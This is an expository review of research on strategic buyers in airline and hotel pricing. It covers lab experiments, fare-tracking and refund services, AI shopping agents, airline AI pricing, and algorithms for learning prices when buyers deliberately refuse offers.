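Williams's main justification for leaving out waiting is that fares rise. On the flights in the 2021 paper, fares typically doubled in the last 60 days before departure, so people who delayed usually paid more. An earlier version, Williams (2017), *Dynamic Airline Pricing and Seat Availability*, adds that even a slight inconvenience in coming back would make travellers decide immediately.

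That version also tested whether travellers rush to buy just before the deadlines for cheaper fares, as many might if they knew that fares jump then. Williams looked for such a rush on flights between Boston and four other cities, and found a statistically significant one only at the three-day deadline. The seven-day deadline is probably the most informative, because nearly 70% of fares rose then, compared with about 20% at 21 days.

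The lack of a rush at the deadlines is evidence against the kind of waiting Lazarev describes. If fares are steady between deadlines, people with uncertain plans should hold off until the last cheap day. The lack of a rush is weaker evidence against the kind of waiting Li describes. A strategic traveller who starts looking for a ticket ten days before departure and expects the fare to rise will buy immediately, just like a myopic one, so there would be no rush at the deadline.

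Fares also rise less steadily than the average suggests. Williams found that increases and cuts were about equally common well before departure. Forty days before the flight, about 10% of fares in the earlier data rose that day and 10% fell, each by roughly $50. Suppose today's fare is $200 and tomorrow's has a 10% chance of being $150 and a 10% chance of being $250. A traveller who values the trip at $400 gains $200 on average whether they buy now or tomorrow, so any cost of checking again is a reason to buy now. A traveller who values it at $210 gains $10 by buying now. If they wait, they gain $60 after a cut, $10 if nothing changes, and nothing after a rise, when they would stay at home. That averages $14, so they should wait if checking again costs less than $4.

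Waiting therefore makes most sense for people who don't much mind missing the trip, which may help to explain why Li found that waiting costs airlines so little. Leisure travellers who look well ahead have the most reason to wait, while most business travellers start looking when fares almost never fall. Li's model misses part of this difference because, in it, the decision to wait doesn't depend on how much a traveller values the trip.

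The argument from rising fares is thus strong for the last two weeks and weaker before that. It may also be weaker on routes with competition, since the few in Williams's sample had smaller fare increases and more frequent cuts than routes with one airline. Williams acknowledges that leaving waiting out of the model could bias the results. If airlines raise fares partly to shape what travellers expect, the model may overstate how many are business travellers and understate how sensitive those travellers are to price.

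Williams also suggests that the deadlines help airlines commit to high late fares, even when a flight has many empty seats. If so, travellers may rarely wait because they have learned from airlines that waiting doesn't get them a lower fare. An airline that began filling those seats with last-minute discounts would give travellers a reason to wait, and estimates made while fares were rising can't show how many would do so.

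## Evidence from hotels and from laboratory experiments

An airline traveller who waits for a lower fare leaves no record of waiting. Hotel guests can often get the same saving without waiting, because many room rates allow free cancellation. They book, keep checking the rate, and rebook if it falls. When guests expect prices to fall, hotel data therefore show cancellations instead of missing sales.

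### Booking first and searching later

Masiero, Viglia and Nieto-Garcia (2020), in *Strategic consumer behavior in online hotel booking*, trace this "book and search" strategy to a 2006 model by Zvi Schwartz, in which price-sensitive guests keep looking after they have booked. Suppose a guest values a room at $230 and today's rate is $200. The hotel has a 30% chance of cutting the rate to $150 and a 30% chance of selling out instead. Buying the room outright gains the guest $30. Waiting without a booking gains $36 on average. Booking with free cancellation gains $45 on average, because the guest benefits from any price cut without the risk of ending up with no room, which usually discourages people from waiting.

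The right to cancel also removes much of the need for foresight. A guest may choose a cancellable rate in case their plans change, happen to see a lower rate a week later, and rebook without having forecast anything. Rebooking alone is therefore weak evidence that a guest is strategic. A guest who pays extra for the right to cancel because they expect the rate to fall would be better evidence.

For the hotel, free cancellation works like a guarantee to refund later price cuts. Suppose 80 guests hold cancellable bookings at $200, and a cut to $150 would attract ten more. The new guests bring in $1,500, but the hotel loses $50 on each existing guest who rebooks. The cut loses money if more than 30 existing guests rebook.

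Hotels have responded by charging more for flexibility. A New York Times report excerpted by Hospitality Net describes hotels offering lower nonrefundable rates because some guests kept booking and cancelling in search of a better deal. According to *Why Hotel-Room Cancellations Disappeared*, Slashdot's 2025 summary of an article in The Atlantic, the main shift began around 2018, when booking sites started to cancel and rebook rooms for customers. Churchill, in *How will evolving hotel cancellation penalties and pricing structures impact travel buyers?*, quotes Hilton's chief executive, Chris Nassetta, as saying that cancellations had "skyrocketed". Hilton introduced flexible, semi-flexible and nonrefundable rates, and set the flexible rate a few percent above its old standard rate. Bargain hunting can't explain all those cancellations, since people also change their plans or hold rooms at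 several hotels while they decide.

### How rebooking distorts a forecast

Suppose the hotel with 80 bookings has 100 rooms and cuts the rate from $200 to $150 two weeks before the stay. Thirty guests cancel and rebook at the lower rate, and ten new guests book. Another eight guests cancel because their plans have changed. The hotel then estimates demand from its booking records, counting each cancellation as a lost guest and each new booking as a new guest.

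| | Estimate from booking records | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who would have stayed at $200 | 42 | 72 |
| Guests attracted by the price cut | 40 | 10 |
| Revenue gained from the cut | $6,000 | $0 |
| Share who cancel | 32% (38 of 120 bookings) | 9% (8 of 90 guests) |

The first two errors make price cuts look better than they are. If the hotel refits its forecast to these records, it will keep fewer rooms for guests who would pay $200 and cut the rate sooner next time. This is the spiral-down effect again, except that the misleading records come from guests who had already agreed to pay the higher price.

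The last error affects overbooking. A hotel that expected 32% to cancel would accept about 146 bookings for its 100 rooms. On a busy night without a price cut, customers would have no reason to rebook, so only about 9% would cancel and about 133 guests would arrive.

A hotel can avoid most of these errors by matching the names on cancelled and new bookings. Matching doesn't help when a guest cancels to take a cheaper room at another hotel, because the first hotel sees only the cancellation. Airlines can't use this method for travellers who wait to book, because those travellers have no earlier booking to match.

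### What hotel studies have measured

Masiero and colleagues tested whether expected price cuts make guests more willing to pay for flexibility. In the summer of 2019, they interviewed 382 independent tourists in Hong Kong who had booked their accommodation online, at an average of $141 a night. Each tourist made ten hypothetical choices between a nonrefundable rate and a more expensive one with free cancellation. The researchers based the rates on what that tourist had paid, varied the time before the stay from 3 to 45 days, and stated the chances that the rate would later fall by 20% or 40%.

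Expected price cuts clearly mattered. On average, one more percentage point of expected discount made up for about 1.8 points of extra cost for the flexible rate. Masiero and colleagues then sorted the tourists into four groups by how they responded:

- Loss avoiders (37%) wanted protection against a change of plans and cared little about price cuts.
- Opportunistic cost minimizers (30%) disliked paying extra and also responded weakly to expected cuts.
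- Moderately strategic consumers (23%) responded fairly strongly to expected cuts.
- Strategic gamblers (9%) responded most strongly, and were also the most willing to gamble in general.

To see how the groups differ, suppose a nonrefundable room costs $100 and a flexible one costs $120, with 30 days to go. If a guest always rebooks after a price cut, the flexible room's expected cost depends on how likely cuts are. The last column below comes from a simulation by Masiero and colleagues.

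| Chance of a 20% cut | Chance of a 40% cut | Expected cost of the flexible room | Groups that prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $108.00 | Loss avoiders |
| 40% | 20% | $100.80 | Also moderately strategic consumers, and strategic gamblers if software rebooks for them |
| 50% | 30% | $93.60 | All four |

Opportunistic cost minimizers switch only when the flexible room is cheaper on average, so they too take account of future prices. The 32% of tourists in the two more strategic groups therefore leaves out some who look ahead. The figure also doesn't measure how many guests rebook in practice. Masiero and colleagues gave respondents the chances of a price cut, which booking sites often don't, so the study tests whether guests would use a forecast but not whether they can make one. The strategic gamblers may also have fewer opportunities to rebook than their answers suggest, because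 only 17% of them had booked their actual trip more than 30 days ahead, compared with 41% of loss avoiders.

Chen and Schwartz (2013), in *On revenue management and last minute booking dynamics*, found that people became more likely to book a room as the date approached if they thought the hotel would probably sell out, and also if they expected a better deal later. The second result may arise because people holding out for a deal have less time left to find one as the stay gets closer. In a separate study described by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Chen varied cancellation fees and deadlines to see how they affected bookings. Masiero and colleagues cite work by Chen, Schwartz and Patrick Vargas as evidence that free cancellation encourages some guests to keep searching.

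Hotel guests who keep searching can often find a lower rate. In *Optimal Dynamic Hotel Pricing*, Rust and Cho (2018) studied 37 months of daily reservations and cancellations at a luxury hotel in a large US city. Rates generally fell as the date of the stay approached if the hotel wasn't busy, but could rise sharply in the last few days if the managers expected to sell out. Airline fares mostly rise in the last weeks before departure, so hotel guests are more likely than airline passengers to find a lower price by searching late, at least for quiet nights.

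The managers regularly ignored their revenue management software's recommended prices because they thought them too low. The airline analysts whom Hortaçsu and colleagues studied had the same complaint and inflated their forecasts. Rust and Cho found that they could approximate the hotel's prices quite well with a simple rule, which was to undercut its competitors' average price by a fixed percentage. The hotel could earn more by dropping this rule and charging well above its competitors when it expected to sell out.

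The evidence on strategic behaviour is much thinner for hotels than for airlines. Li and colleagues estimated the share of strategic air travellers from actual bookings in many markets, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for hotels. The main hotel evidence is from hypothetical choices by tourists in one city and price records from one hotel. The lack of an estimate is surprising, because a hotel's own records show both the cancellation and the new booking when a guest rebooks, but those records are usually confidential. Rust and Cho used the records they had to explain how the hotel sets prices, not to estimate how many guests rebook.

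### Experiments with a known price cut

Researchers who use sales data have to guess what a product was worth to each customer and what price the customer expected. Laboratory researchers can set both. They tell each participant what an item is worth, pay them the difference between that value and the price, and calculate whether buying or waiting was the better choice.

Nikolay Osadchiy and Elliot Bendoly ran an experiment in which a simulated seller committed to a price cut at the end of the season. Participants could buy at the regular price or wait for the lower one and risk the item selling out. Osadchiy and Bendoly estimated that 77% strategically delay, several times the usual airline estimate. Their participants knew the later price and had to judge only whether the item would still be available, whereas an airline traveller also has to forecast the fare. Both estimates could be right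 if many people are willing to wait for a price cut they know about, but few can predict one.

People may also weigh delay and risk differently from the customers in pricing models. In the two-period example, each customer discounts the next period by a constant factor and values a 50% chance of getting the item half as much as a certainty. *Behavioral Anomalies in Consumer Wait-or-Buy Decisions and Their Implications for Markdown Management* (Baucells, Osadchiy and Ovchinnikov, 2014) collects earlier experiments that contradict these assumptions.

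| Original choice | Share choosing the first option | Change to the choice | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9 for certain, or an 80% chance of €12 | 58% | Both chances cut to a tenth | 22% |
| 100 guilders now, or 110 in four weeks | 82% | Both payments delayed by 26 weeks | 37% |
| €5 for certain in a month, or a 90% chance of €5 now | 43% | Both amounts raised to €100 | 81% |

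Under the standard model, none of these changes should affect the choice. The first two results suggest that people particularly dislike giving up something certain or immediate. Once an option involves some risk or delay, adding more matters less. The third result suggests that people are more patient when more is at stake.

Baucells and colleagues built these patterns into a model of customers who choose between buying now and waiting for a price cut. They then ran their own experiment to estimate how strong the patterns are. Before each session, they sealed one of the choices in an envelope for each participant. Afterwards, they carried out the participant's decision on that choice, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully. Most participants switched from buying to waiting at a clear point.

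With these estimates, the seller's best price cut was 5% to 10% larger than under the standard model, and its revenue was 1% to 1.5% higher. A larger cut draws more people into the later sale, which makes a sell-out more likely. Shoppers who were going to buy early would give up a certain purchase by waiting, so they respond strongly to this extra risk and still buy early. Hotel guests with free cancellation have a guaranteed room from the start, so the dislike of risk that makes shoppers buy early probably does little to stop these guests from rebooking.

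### Experiments in which buyers must forecast

Buyers face a harder test when they must predict a price that the seller hasn't yet chosen. Mak, Rapoport and Gisches (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing Decisions and Seller-Buyer Interactions under Capacity Constraints*, studied this in ten small markets with 210 participants, mostly business students. Each market had one seller and 20 buyers and ran for 63 rounds, with participants taking turns as the seller. In every round, the buyers' values ranged from 45 to 235 in steps of 10, assigned at random. The seller set a price, buyers decided whether to buy, and the seller then set a second price for anything left over. Gains in the second period counted for half. Participants earned an average of about $12 or $17, depending on the stock level, plus $5 for taking part.

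Half of the markets had 16 items to sell in each round. In equilibrium, the seller charges 100 and then 80. A buyer with value v does better by buying early if

v − 100 ≥ 0.5(v − 80),

which means that v must be at least 120. The 12 buyers with values of 125 or more therefore buy early, and the next four buy at 80. The seller earns 12 × 100 + 0.5 × 4 × 80 = 1,360 points. Buyers with values of 105 and 115 could gain by paying 100 but do better by waiting.

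The other markets had only nine items, where the equilibrium price is 150. Exactly nine buyers are willing to pay that, so everything sells in the first period and no one has a reason to wait. Strategic and myopic buyers behave differently in these markets only when the seller charges too much.

In both kinds of market, the number of people who tried to buy early was usually closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the number expected if buyers were myopic. But more people than predicted in equilibrium tried to buy early at high prices, and fewer did at low prices. With 16 items, this made a first price of 120 more profitable than the equilibrium price of 100.

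| First price, with 16 items | Early buyers if all are strategic | Early buyers if all are myopic | Seller's profit if all are strategic | Average profit in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 14 | 1,360 | 1,349 |
| 120 | 8 | 12 | 1,280 | 1,401 |

The profit of 1,401 implies that, on balance, one or two of the four buyers who should have waited at a price of 120 bought early instead. Sellers partly took advantage of this, charging more than the equilibrium price in half of the rounds and exactly that price in another quarter. A seller who assumed that every buyer was strategic would have given up about 4% of the profit available at a price of 120.

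Mak, Rapoport, Gisches and Han, in *Purchasing Scarce Products Under Dynamic Pricing* (2014), ran an earlier experiment with a computer program as the seller and also found that total demand was close to equilibrium. But a minority of buyers remained completely myopic even after practice, so the most profitable price could be considerably higher than it would be if all buyers were fully strategic.

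The equilibrium is a useful benchmark in these experiments because there is normally only one. But Song and Zhao (2016), in *Strategic customer behavior facing possible stockout*, showed that there may be several when the seller fixes both stock and prices in advance, as in Liu and van Ryzin's example of self-fulfilling expectations.

### Forecasting skill and learning

These experiments can show how well individual buyers forecast, which Li's airline data could not, because researchers can check each buyer's decisions separately. Mak, Rapoport and Gisches found that buyers differed greatly in skill. Some bought when they should have waited, and others did the reverse. These mistakes partly cancelled out, so buyers as a group looked more skilful than many of them were. A seller who saw only total sales could easily overestimate how well individual customers forecast.

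Practice helped in some conditions. With nine items, buyers made fewer mistakes of both kinds as the rounds went on, and sellers raised their first price towards the equilibrium. With 16 items, neither buyers nor sellers changed significantly, even though buyers had more reason to wait. The small rewards may partly explain this, since at a first price of 120, buying too early cost a buyer at most 17.5 points, or about four cents.

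Learning was clearer in the 2014 experiment, where individual buyers tended to become more strategic during the session. Mak, Rapoport and Gisches suggest that those buyers may have worked out some of the program's rules, which would make the result less informative about human sellers. It may be more informative about airlines and hotels, whose customers also face pricing software. According to *Dynamic pricing with multiple consumers and alternating offers under retailer competition*, buyers also waited more with practice when two retailers took turns making offers, and prices fell towards the equilibrium.

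Participants had advantages that few travellers have. In the 2018 experiment, they knew how many items were for sale and how buyers' values were distributed, played the same game 63 times with the same people, and could look up the results of every previous round. Someone who flies twice a year, on different routes, gets much less practice and rarely finds out what would have happened if they had waited. The experiments show that many people can learn to anticipate prices under good conditions, but not how many travellers have done so.

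Field experiments would be more realistic, but customers who wait can distort their results too. A common method is to alternate between two prices and compare sales. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) shows that customers who arrive at the higher price may wait for the lower one. This reduces sales at the higher price and increases them at the lower one, so the seller overestimates how strongly customers would respond to a permanent price change.

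## Software that times purchases for the customer

Participants in the laboratory markets needed dozens of rounds of practice to learn when to wait, and many never learned. Customers who use software don't need skill or patience, because it tracks prices and alerts them when to buy. The share of customers who act strategically can therefore rise as fast as people install the software.

### Advice to buy or wait

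Farecast, a website that opened to the public in 2006, was the first well-known service of this kind. It grew out of research by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who published the method with colleagues in 2003 in *To Buy or Not to Buy*. They collected more than 12,000 fares over 41 days and trained a program to recognize the patterns that preceded rises and falls. Although the program used only posted fares and had no data on unsold seats, its advice in a simulation saved travellers 61.8% of what they could have saved by knowing every future fare.

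Farecast predicted whether the lowest fare for a trip would rise or fall over the next week, and advised the traveller to buy or wait. The company reported that its predictions were right about 75% of the time, citing an outside audit. Microsoft bought Farecast in 2008, built it into Bing's travel pages, and dropped the predictions in 2014.

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing which trips it covers. By Li's figures for 2005, a service that always advised buying would have been right about 60% of the time, and more than 96% of the time between the last two weeks before departure. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the price change. A traveller who saves $10 on each of three correct predictions and loses $60 on a wrong one is $30 worse off.

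Farecast partly answered Kleywegt's objection that buyers may lack the data and computing power to be strategic. A forecasting service has both, and its forecasts don't require knowledge of the airline's pricing policy as long as past fares help predict future ones.

### When many customers follow one forecast

Better forecasts matter most where many travellers already try to time their purchases but often guess wrong. If 25% of travellers are strategic and 40% of those foresee a fare cut, they delay 10% of all sales. A service that raised the 40% to 75% would nearly double the delayed sales, to about 19% of the total. Where strategic travellers already forecast well, the service would have to persuade myopic travellers to wait in order to delay many more sales.

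Software can also increase the share of strategic customers by making it easier to be strategic, which Aflaki and colleagues treat as the deciding factor in whether customers do it. In the two-period example, a seller that charges the prices meant for myopic customers earns 0.298 per customer when 10% are strategic. If an app raises the share to 50%, revenue falls by about 19%, to 0.242, and the seller would do better with a constant price. An optimizer fitted to last year's customers would not predict this drop.

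Customers who all follow the same forecast will also make the same error in the same week, whereas buyers' errors in the laboratory markets partly cancelled out. If many people follow advice to wait, sales drop, and the airline's software may cut the fare. The service would then count its prediction as correct, though its own advice had helped cause the price drop. There seems to be no estimate of whether Farecast ever had enough users for this to matter.

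### Claiming the difference after purchase

Newer services keep checking the fare after the traveller buys a ticket and claim the difference if it drops, so they don't need to forecast prices. Hotel guests do much the same when they rebook by hand. According to *航空AI定价升级 初创公司助乘客自动追回票价差* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, these services became practical because US airlines dropped change fees on most nonrefundable tickets after the pandemic. Before that, the fee could easily have exceeded the saving.

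*AI-agenterna hittar pengar efter flygresan* (Cavling, 2026) describes three American start-ups that recover money for customers. Junova keeps 20% of the money, Refare keeps 25%, and JetBack charges $100 a year. JetBack is therefore cheaper than Refare for someone who recovers more than $400 a year, and cheaper than Junova above $500.

The only figures on results come from the companies, which have an interest in making price drops look common. Junova says it followed 10,000 flights from September 2025 to July 2026, and that the fare fell after booking at least once on about 22% of them and more than once on roughly 9%. JetBack says it has recovered $2.4 million for its customers since it started in early 2025. That is tiny compared with airline revenue, since Delta alone takes in more than $50 billion a year. But larger companies are adding similar features. Going (2026), a flight-deals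 app that says it has helped more than 10 million travellers, announced price-drop tracking for its members in September.

Suppose the average drop is $150, the saving Going advertises, and that Junova's 22% applies to every ticket. A traveller would then recover about $33 per ticket before fees, and would need to buy about 15 tickets a year for JetBack to be cheaper than Junova. Many refunds are also worth less than cash, because the airline issues them as credit towards another of its flights.

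Widespread use of these services could make fares steadier. Refunds discourage a seller from cutting prices only if buyers claim them, and software makes sure that they do. In the two-period example, suppose half of the customers have bought at 0.5, expecting the price to hold. If a share s of them will claim a refund, a later cut to price p gains the seller

(0.5 − p)(p − 0.5s).

The first factor is the number of new buyers. The second is the price each one pays minus the refunds the cut triggers per new buyer. The best later price is 0.25 + 0.25s.

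| Early buyers who claim refunds | Best later price | Seller's gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.0400 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.0156 |
| 90% | 0.475 | 0.0006 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

If half of the early buyers use the software, the seller gains only a quarter as much from cutting the price, and the most profitable cut is half as large. The services would then have fewer refunds to claim, and customers would have less reason to wait. This assumes the airline keeps paying refunds, which it can stop doing.

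Alaska Airlines has already made fare-drop claims harder. Cavling reports that in early October 2026 the airline stopped letting customer service staff adjust a ticket merely because the fare had fallen. Customers must instead cancel and rebook under the rules of their ticket. Refare's founder, Justin Dombrow, said he feared being shut out if other airlines did the same. The new procedure may also distort Alaska's demand records, just as cancelling and rebooking distorts a hotel's.

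### AI agents as buyers

A general-purpose AI agent could do the same work without a specialist company. AirHelp keeps 35% of the compensation it wins for delayed passengers, and Cavling asks why travellers would pay that if their own agent could file the claim. An agent can also search for a trip, decide when to buy it and make the payment, so it could combine advice like Farecast's with refunds like JetBack's at almost no extra cost to the traveller.

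Experiments with AI buyers have so far tested what they choose more than when they buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop on a mock retail website, and randomly varied the products' prices, ratings and positions on the page. The models generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, but differed greatly in how much weight they gave each. A product's position on the page also strongly affected its sales. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents representing customers dealt with AI agents representing businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so the speed of a business's reply mattered far more than the quality of its offer.

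Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the size of these effects may have changed. The results still show that an AI buyer can be attentive and tireless but easy for a seller to exploit. Neither experiment tested whether agents would wait for a lower price. An agent that accepts the first offer is closer to a myopic customer, so giving everyone an agent would raise the share of strategic customers only if the agents compare today's offer with later ones.

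Airlines may not let AI agents time purchases for customers. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). United cited security and federal rules. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes passages of the report in which the airline warns that sharing account details with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make purchases or spend frequent-flyer miles by mistake. The airline adds that checking in through an agent could break federal regulations, including a requirement that travellers personally confirm that their luggage contains nothing banned.

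Commentators have suggested commercial motives. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary on top of search engines, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. He added that flight searches cost airlines money, and that agents make a lot of them. Aviation Week describes a wider worry that airlines will lose influence over pricing, extras and loyalty schemes if agents control booking. United has not given any of these reasons, or said that it wants to stop customers from timing their purchases.

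United's ban on AI agents goes well beyond the risks that the airline describes. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the new contract terms, which define an AI agent as any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" to search for, book or manage a United product for a passenger. The definition applies even if the passenger approves each step. It includes fare searches, which need no password and can't cause an accidental purchase. On a plain reading, it also covers software that rebooks a ticket after a price drop.

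Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United's website terms require written permission for AI agents but allow search engines to index public pages. United could therefore choose which agents its customers may use, and possibly set conditions on what those agents do. The rule will be hard to enforce against an agent that works through the traveller's own browser, so it may restrain companies more than individuals.

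### AI on the seller's side

Airlines are adopting AI at the same time. According to Constantin, analysts used to rely on rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20% once a flight was a quarter full, whereas the new models use dozens of variables to adjust fares continuously. PYMNTS's *Airlines' AI-Powered Pricing Could Mean Fewer Cheap Fares* reports that the models learn from past bookings and seasonal trends, and track competitors' fares and capacity.

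Delta's plan to use AI for 20% of its domestic fares drew the most attention, but Virgin Atlantic has used Fetcherr's software since 2023, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In August 2025, American, Southwest, Alaska and United told the newspaper that they did not use AI to determine fares. It is unclear whether they meant "AI" to include the forecasting and optimization software that all large airlines have used for decades.

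Better repricing leaves strategic customers fewer bargains to wait for on busy routes, but it may create some on quiet routes by cutting fares to fill empty seats. The Points Guy expects more frequent changes in both directions. A person who checks fares once a week would miss many brief cuts, but software that checks constantly would catch them. Frequent repricing therefore costs an airline more as more of its passengers use refund services.

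The main controversy is about personalized fares, also called surveillance pricing, where a seller uses data about an individual to set that person's price. View from the Wing's *Airlines Now Quietly Let AI Set Ticket Prices* explains the appeal: an airline wants to offer a low fare to a leisure traveller without also offering it to a business traveller who would have paid more. If it could do this perfectly, flexible customers would never see the low fare, which would remove the usual cause of the spiral-down effect. The article argues that AI could let airlines offer more low fares this way, and that personalized pricing has been an industry goal for about fifteen years.

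There is good evidence of that ambition, but no public proof that any US airline sets fares from personal data. Good Morning America reports that Delta told senators, "Our ticket pricing never takes into account personal data". Truthout quotes a longer statement that also denies that Delta is testing or planning individualized prices. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, told Congress that none of its members use surveillance pricing and that he would support a ban.

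These denials leave room for AI that sets a different fare for each flight and moment but the same fare for everyone who looks at that moment. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because fares change so often that two people who see different prices may simply have searched at different times. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is now looking into whether airlines personalize fares, according to Cudahy (2026), in *Are airlines really using 'personalized' pricing for flights?*

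The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some frequent Delta customers had considered hiding their identity with private browsing or a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Others thought personalized pricing might help them if their data showed that they refused to pay more. Even if Delta's denials are true, customers who believe the software tracks them have a reason to change the data it collects.

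## Learning prices from buyers who know they are being studied

Customers who hide their identity from an airline are trying to change what its software learns about them. A company that books the same hotel every week does the same when it turns down a good rate to get a lower one later.

Most research on the problem concerns online advertising. Websites sell advertising space in automated auctions, where the highest bidder pays the higher of the second-highest bid and the seller's minimum, called the reserve price. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) explains that advertisers target their bids so precisely that many auctions attract only one bidder, who in effect accepts or rejects the reserve price. The same advertiser may do this thousands of times a day. Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found signs of strategic bidding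 in search advertising in 2007, but there is little other field evidence. The results below are theorems and simulations.

### How one refusal fools a price search

Suppose the company values the room at $80, but the hotel knows only that the value is between $0 and $100. The hotel charges $50 in the first week. It then tries $75, halfway between $50 and $100, if the company accepts, or $25 if the company refuses. The hotel keeps halving the remaining range.

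| Week | Price, honest company | Company's gain | Price, company that refuses once | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 (refused) | $0 |
| 2 | $75.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $55.00 |
| 3 | $87.50 (refused) | $0 | $37.50 | $42.50 |
| 4 | $81.25 (refused) | $0 | $43.75 | $36.25 |
| 5 | $78.13 | $1.88 | $46.88 | $33.13 |
| 6 | $79.69 | $0.31 | $48.44 | $31.56 |
| Total | | $37.19 | | $198.44 |

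The hotel's software treats the first refusal as proof that the room is worth less than $50 to the company, so it never charges $50 again. The hotel then loses at least $30 a week for as long as the company keeps booking. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) that a single lie is enough to mislead this kind of search.

More cautious learning algorithms have the same weakness. Many guarantee low regret, meaning they earn almost as much as the best fixed price chosen in hindsight. But if the company refuses everything above $20, the best fixed price in hindsight is $20, so an algorithm that learns to charge $20 has almost no regret, even though the hotel earns only a quarter of what the company would have paid. Amin and colleagues note that the lower an algorithm's regret, the faster it falls to the price the buyer wants.

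A simple case shows when refusing pays. Suppose the price stays at p if the buyer accepts it, but falls by δ for good if the buyer refuses once. The buyer values each purchase at v and discounts each round by a factor of γ. Refusing is better if

v − p < γδ/(1 − γ).

The left side is the gain the buyer gives up today, and the right side is the present value of all the later savings. If the company gives up $30 by refusing, a permanent price cut of $30 makes refusing worthwhile if γ is above 0.5. A cut of $10 does so only if γ is above 0.75, and a cut of $1 only if γ is above about 0.97.

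### A buyer as patient as the seller

Amin and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The buyer's value vₜ comes from a distribution that the buyer knows and the seller doesn't. The seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance and keeps to it. The buyer then chooses the responses that maximize the expected total of

γₜaₜ(vₜ − pₜ)

over all rounds, where aₜ is 1 if the buyer accepts the price pₜ and 0 otherwise. The discount γₜ never rises over time. The seller doesn't discount at all.

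Because ordinary regret misses the damage from lying, Amin and colleagues defined strategic regret as

T × p\* × P(v ≥ p\*) − (the seller's expected revenue),

where p\* is the best fixed price against an honest buyer. When the company refuses everything above $20, the hotel's strategic regret is about $60 a week.

The lowest possible strategic regret depends on the buyer's horizon, T_γ, the sum of the discounts γₜ. A buyer with a constant discount factor of 0.95 has a horizon of at most 20 rounds, however long the selling lasts. Amin and colleagues proved that, with values between 0 and 1, every algorithm has a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round doesn't shrink towards zero.

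The seller can still quickly get a good estimate of such a patient buyer's values by picking every price at random, since the buyer then has no reason to lie. But the seller can't profit from the estimate, because any algorithm that used it would give the buyer a reason to behave differently from the start. In effect, the algorithm is a menu, in which each way of behaving gets the buyer a certain number of purchases at certain prices. The buyer picks the item that is best for it, so the seller does no better than if it had offered a similar menu once, without learning anything.

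Amin and colleagues argue that buyers are usually less patient than sellers, because an advertiser wants to reach people soon after they look at its products. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) still assumes a patient seller and an impatient buyer. This assumption is less convincing for a company that books hotel rooms regularly. A company that books every week for ten years and discounts the future by 5% a year has a discounted horizon of about 407 weeks, out of 520.

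When the buyer is less patient, a simple algorithm works. The seller starts at the highest possible price and cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price never changes. For 10,000 rounds, Amin and colleagues' formula sets each cut at about 1%. Suppose the buyer always values the item at 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.95. The buyer refuses 40 times and then pays 0.67, so the seller loses about 16% of the revenue it could have earned. An honest buyer would refuse 23 times, and the seller would lose 0.8%. For a million rounds, each cut is about 0.1%, and the loss to the strategic buyer falls to about 2%. In general, strategic regret grows no faster than T_γ√T.

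If the buyer's value changes from round to round, the seller has to keep testing prices. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The seller tries every price several times at the start of a phase, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. A buyer who lies during the tests gives up purchases to get a lower price later in the phase. The seller therefore tests for longer than accuracy requires, so that a lying buyer gives up more purchases and has less time to benefit from the lower price. The regret is roughly T^α + T_γ^(1/α), where the seller chooses α between 0 and 1.

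### Making lies more expensive

Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that every algorithm that only cuts its price until the first acceptance has a worst-case regret of at least order √T, even against an honest buyer. Large cuts may take the price well below the buyer's value, and small cuts waste many rounds.

They instead modified a faster search by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton. The search raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and continues with much smaller steps. In a million rounds, it needs at most about six refusals. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's change is to repeat each refused price until the buyer has turned it down r times. In the simple case above, refusing then pays only if

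v − p < γʳδ/(1 − γʳ).

If γ is 0.9 and the later price cut is $10, the company would give up a gain of up to $90 when one refusal is enough to get the cut. When it has to refuse three times, it would give up only about $27 a week, so it accepts the room at $50. The hotel must commit to the penalty, because it has to keep asking for a price that it expects the company to refuse.

Many searches never go back above a price once they have moved below it, so a few lies are enough to keep the price too low forever. Drutsa (2017) proved in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions with strategic buyer* that if such an algorithm doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T, and can cut its price twice below the opening offer, its regret against some buyers is proportional to T.

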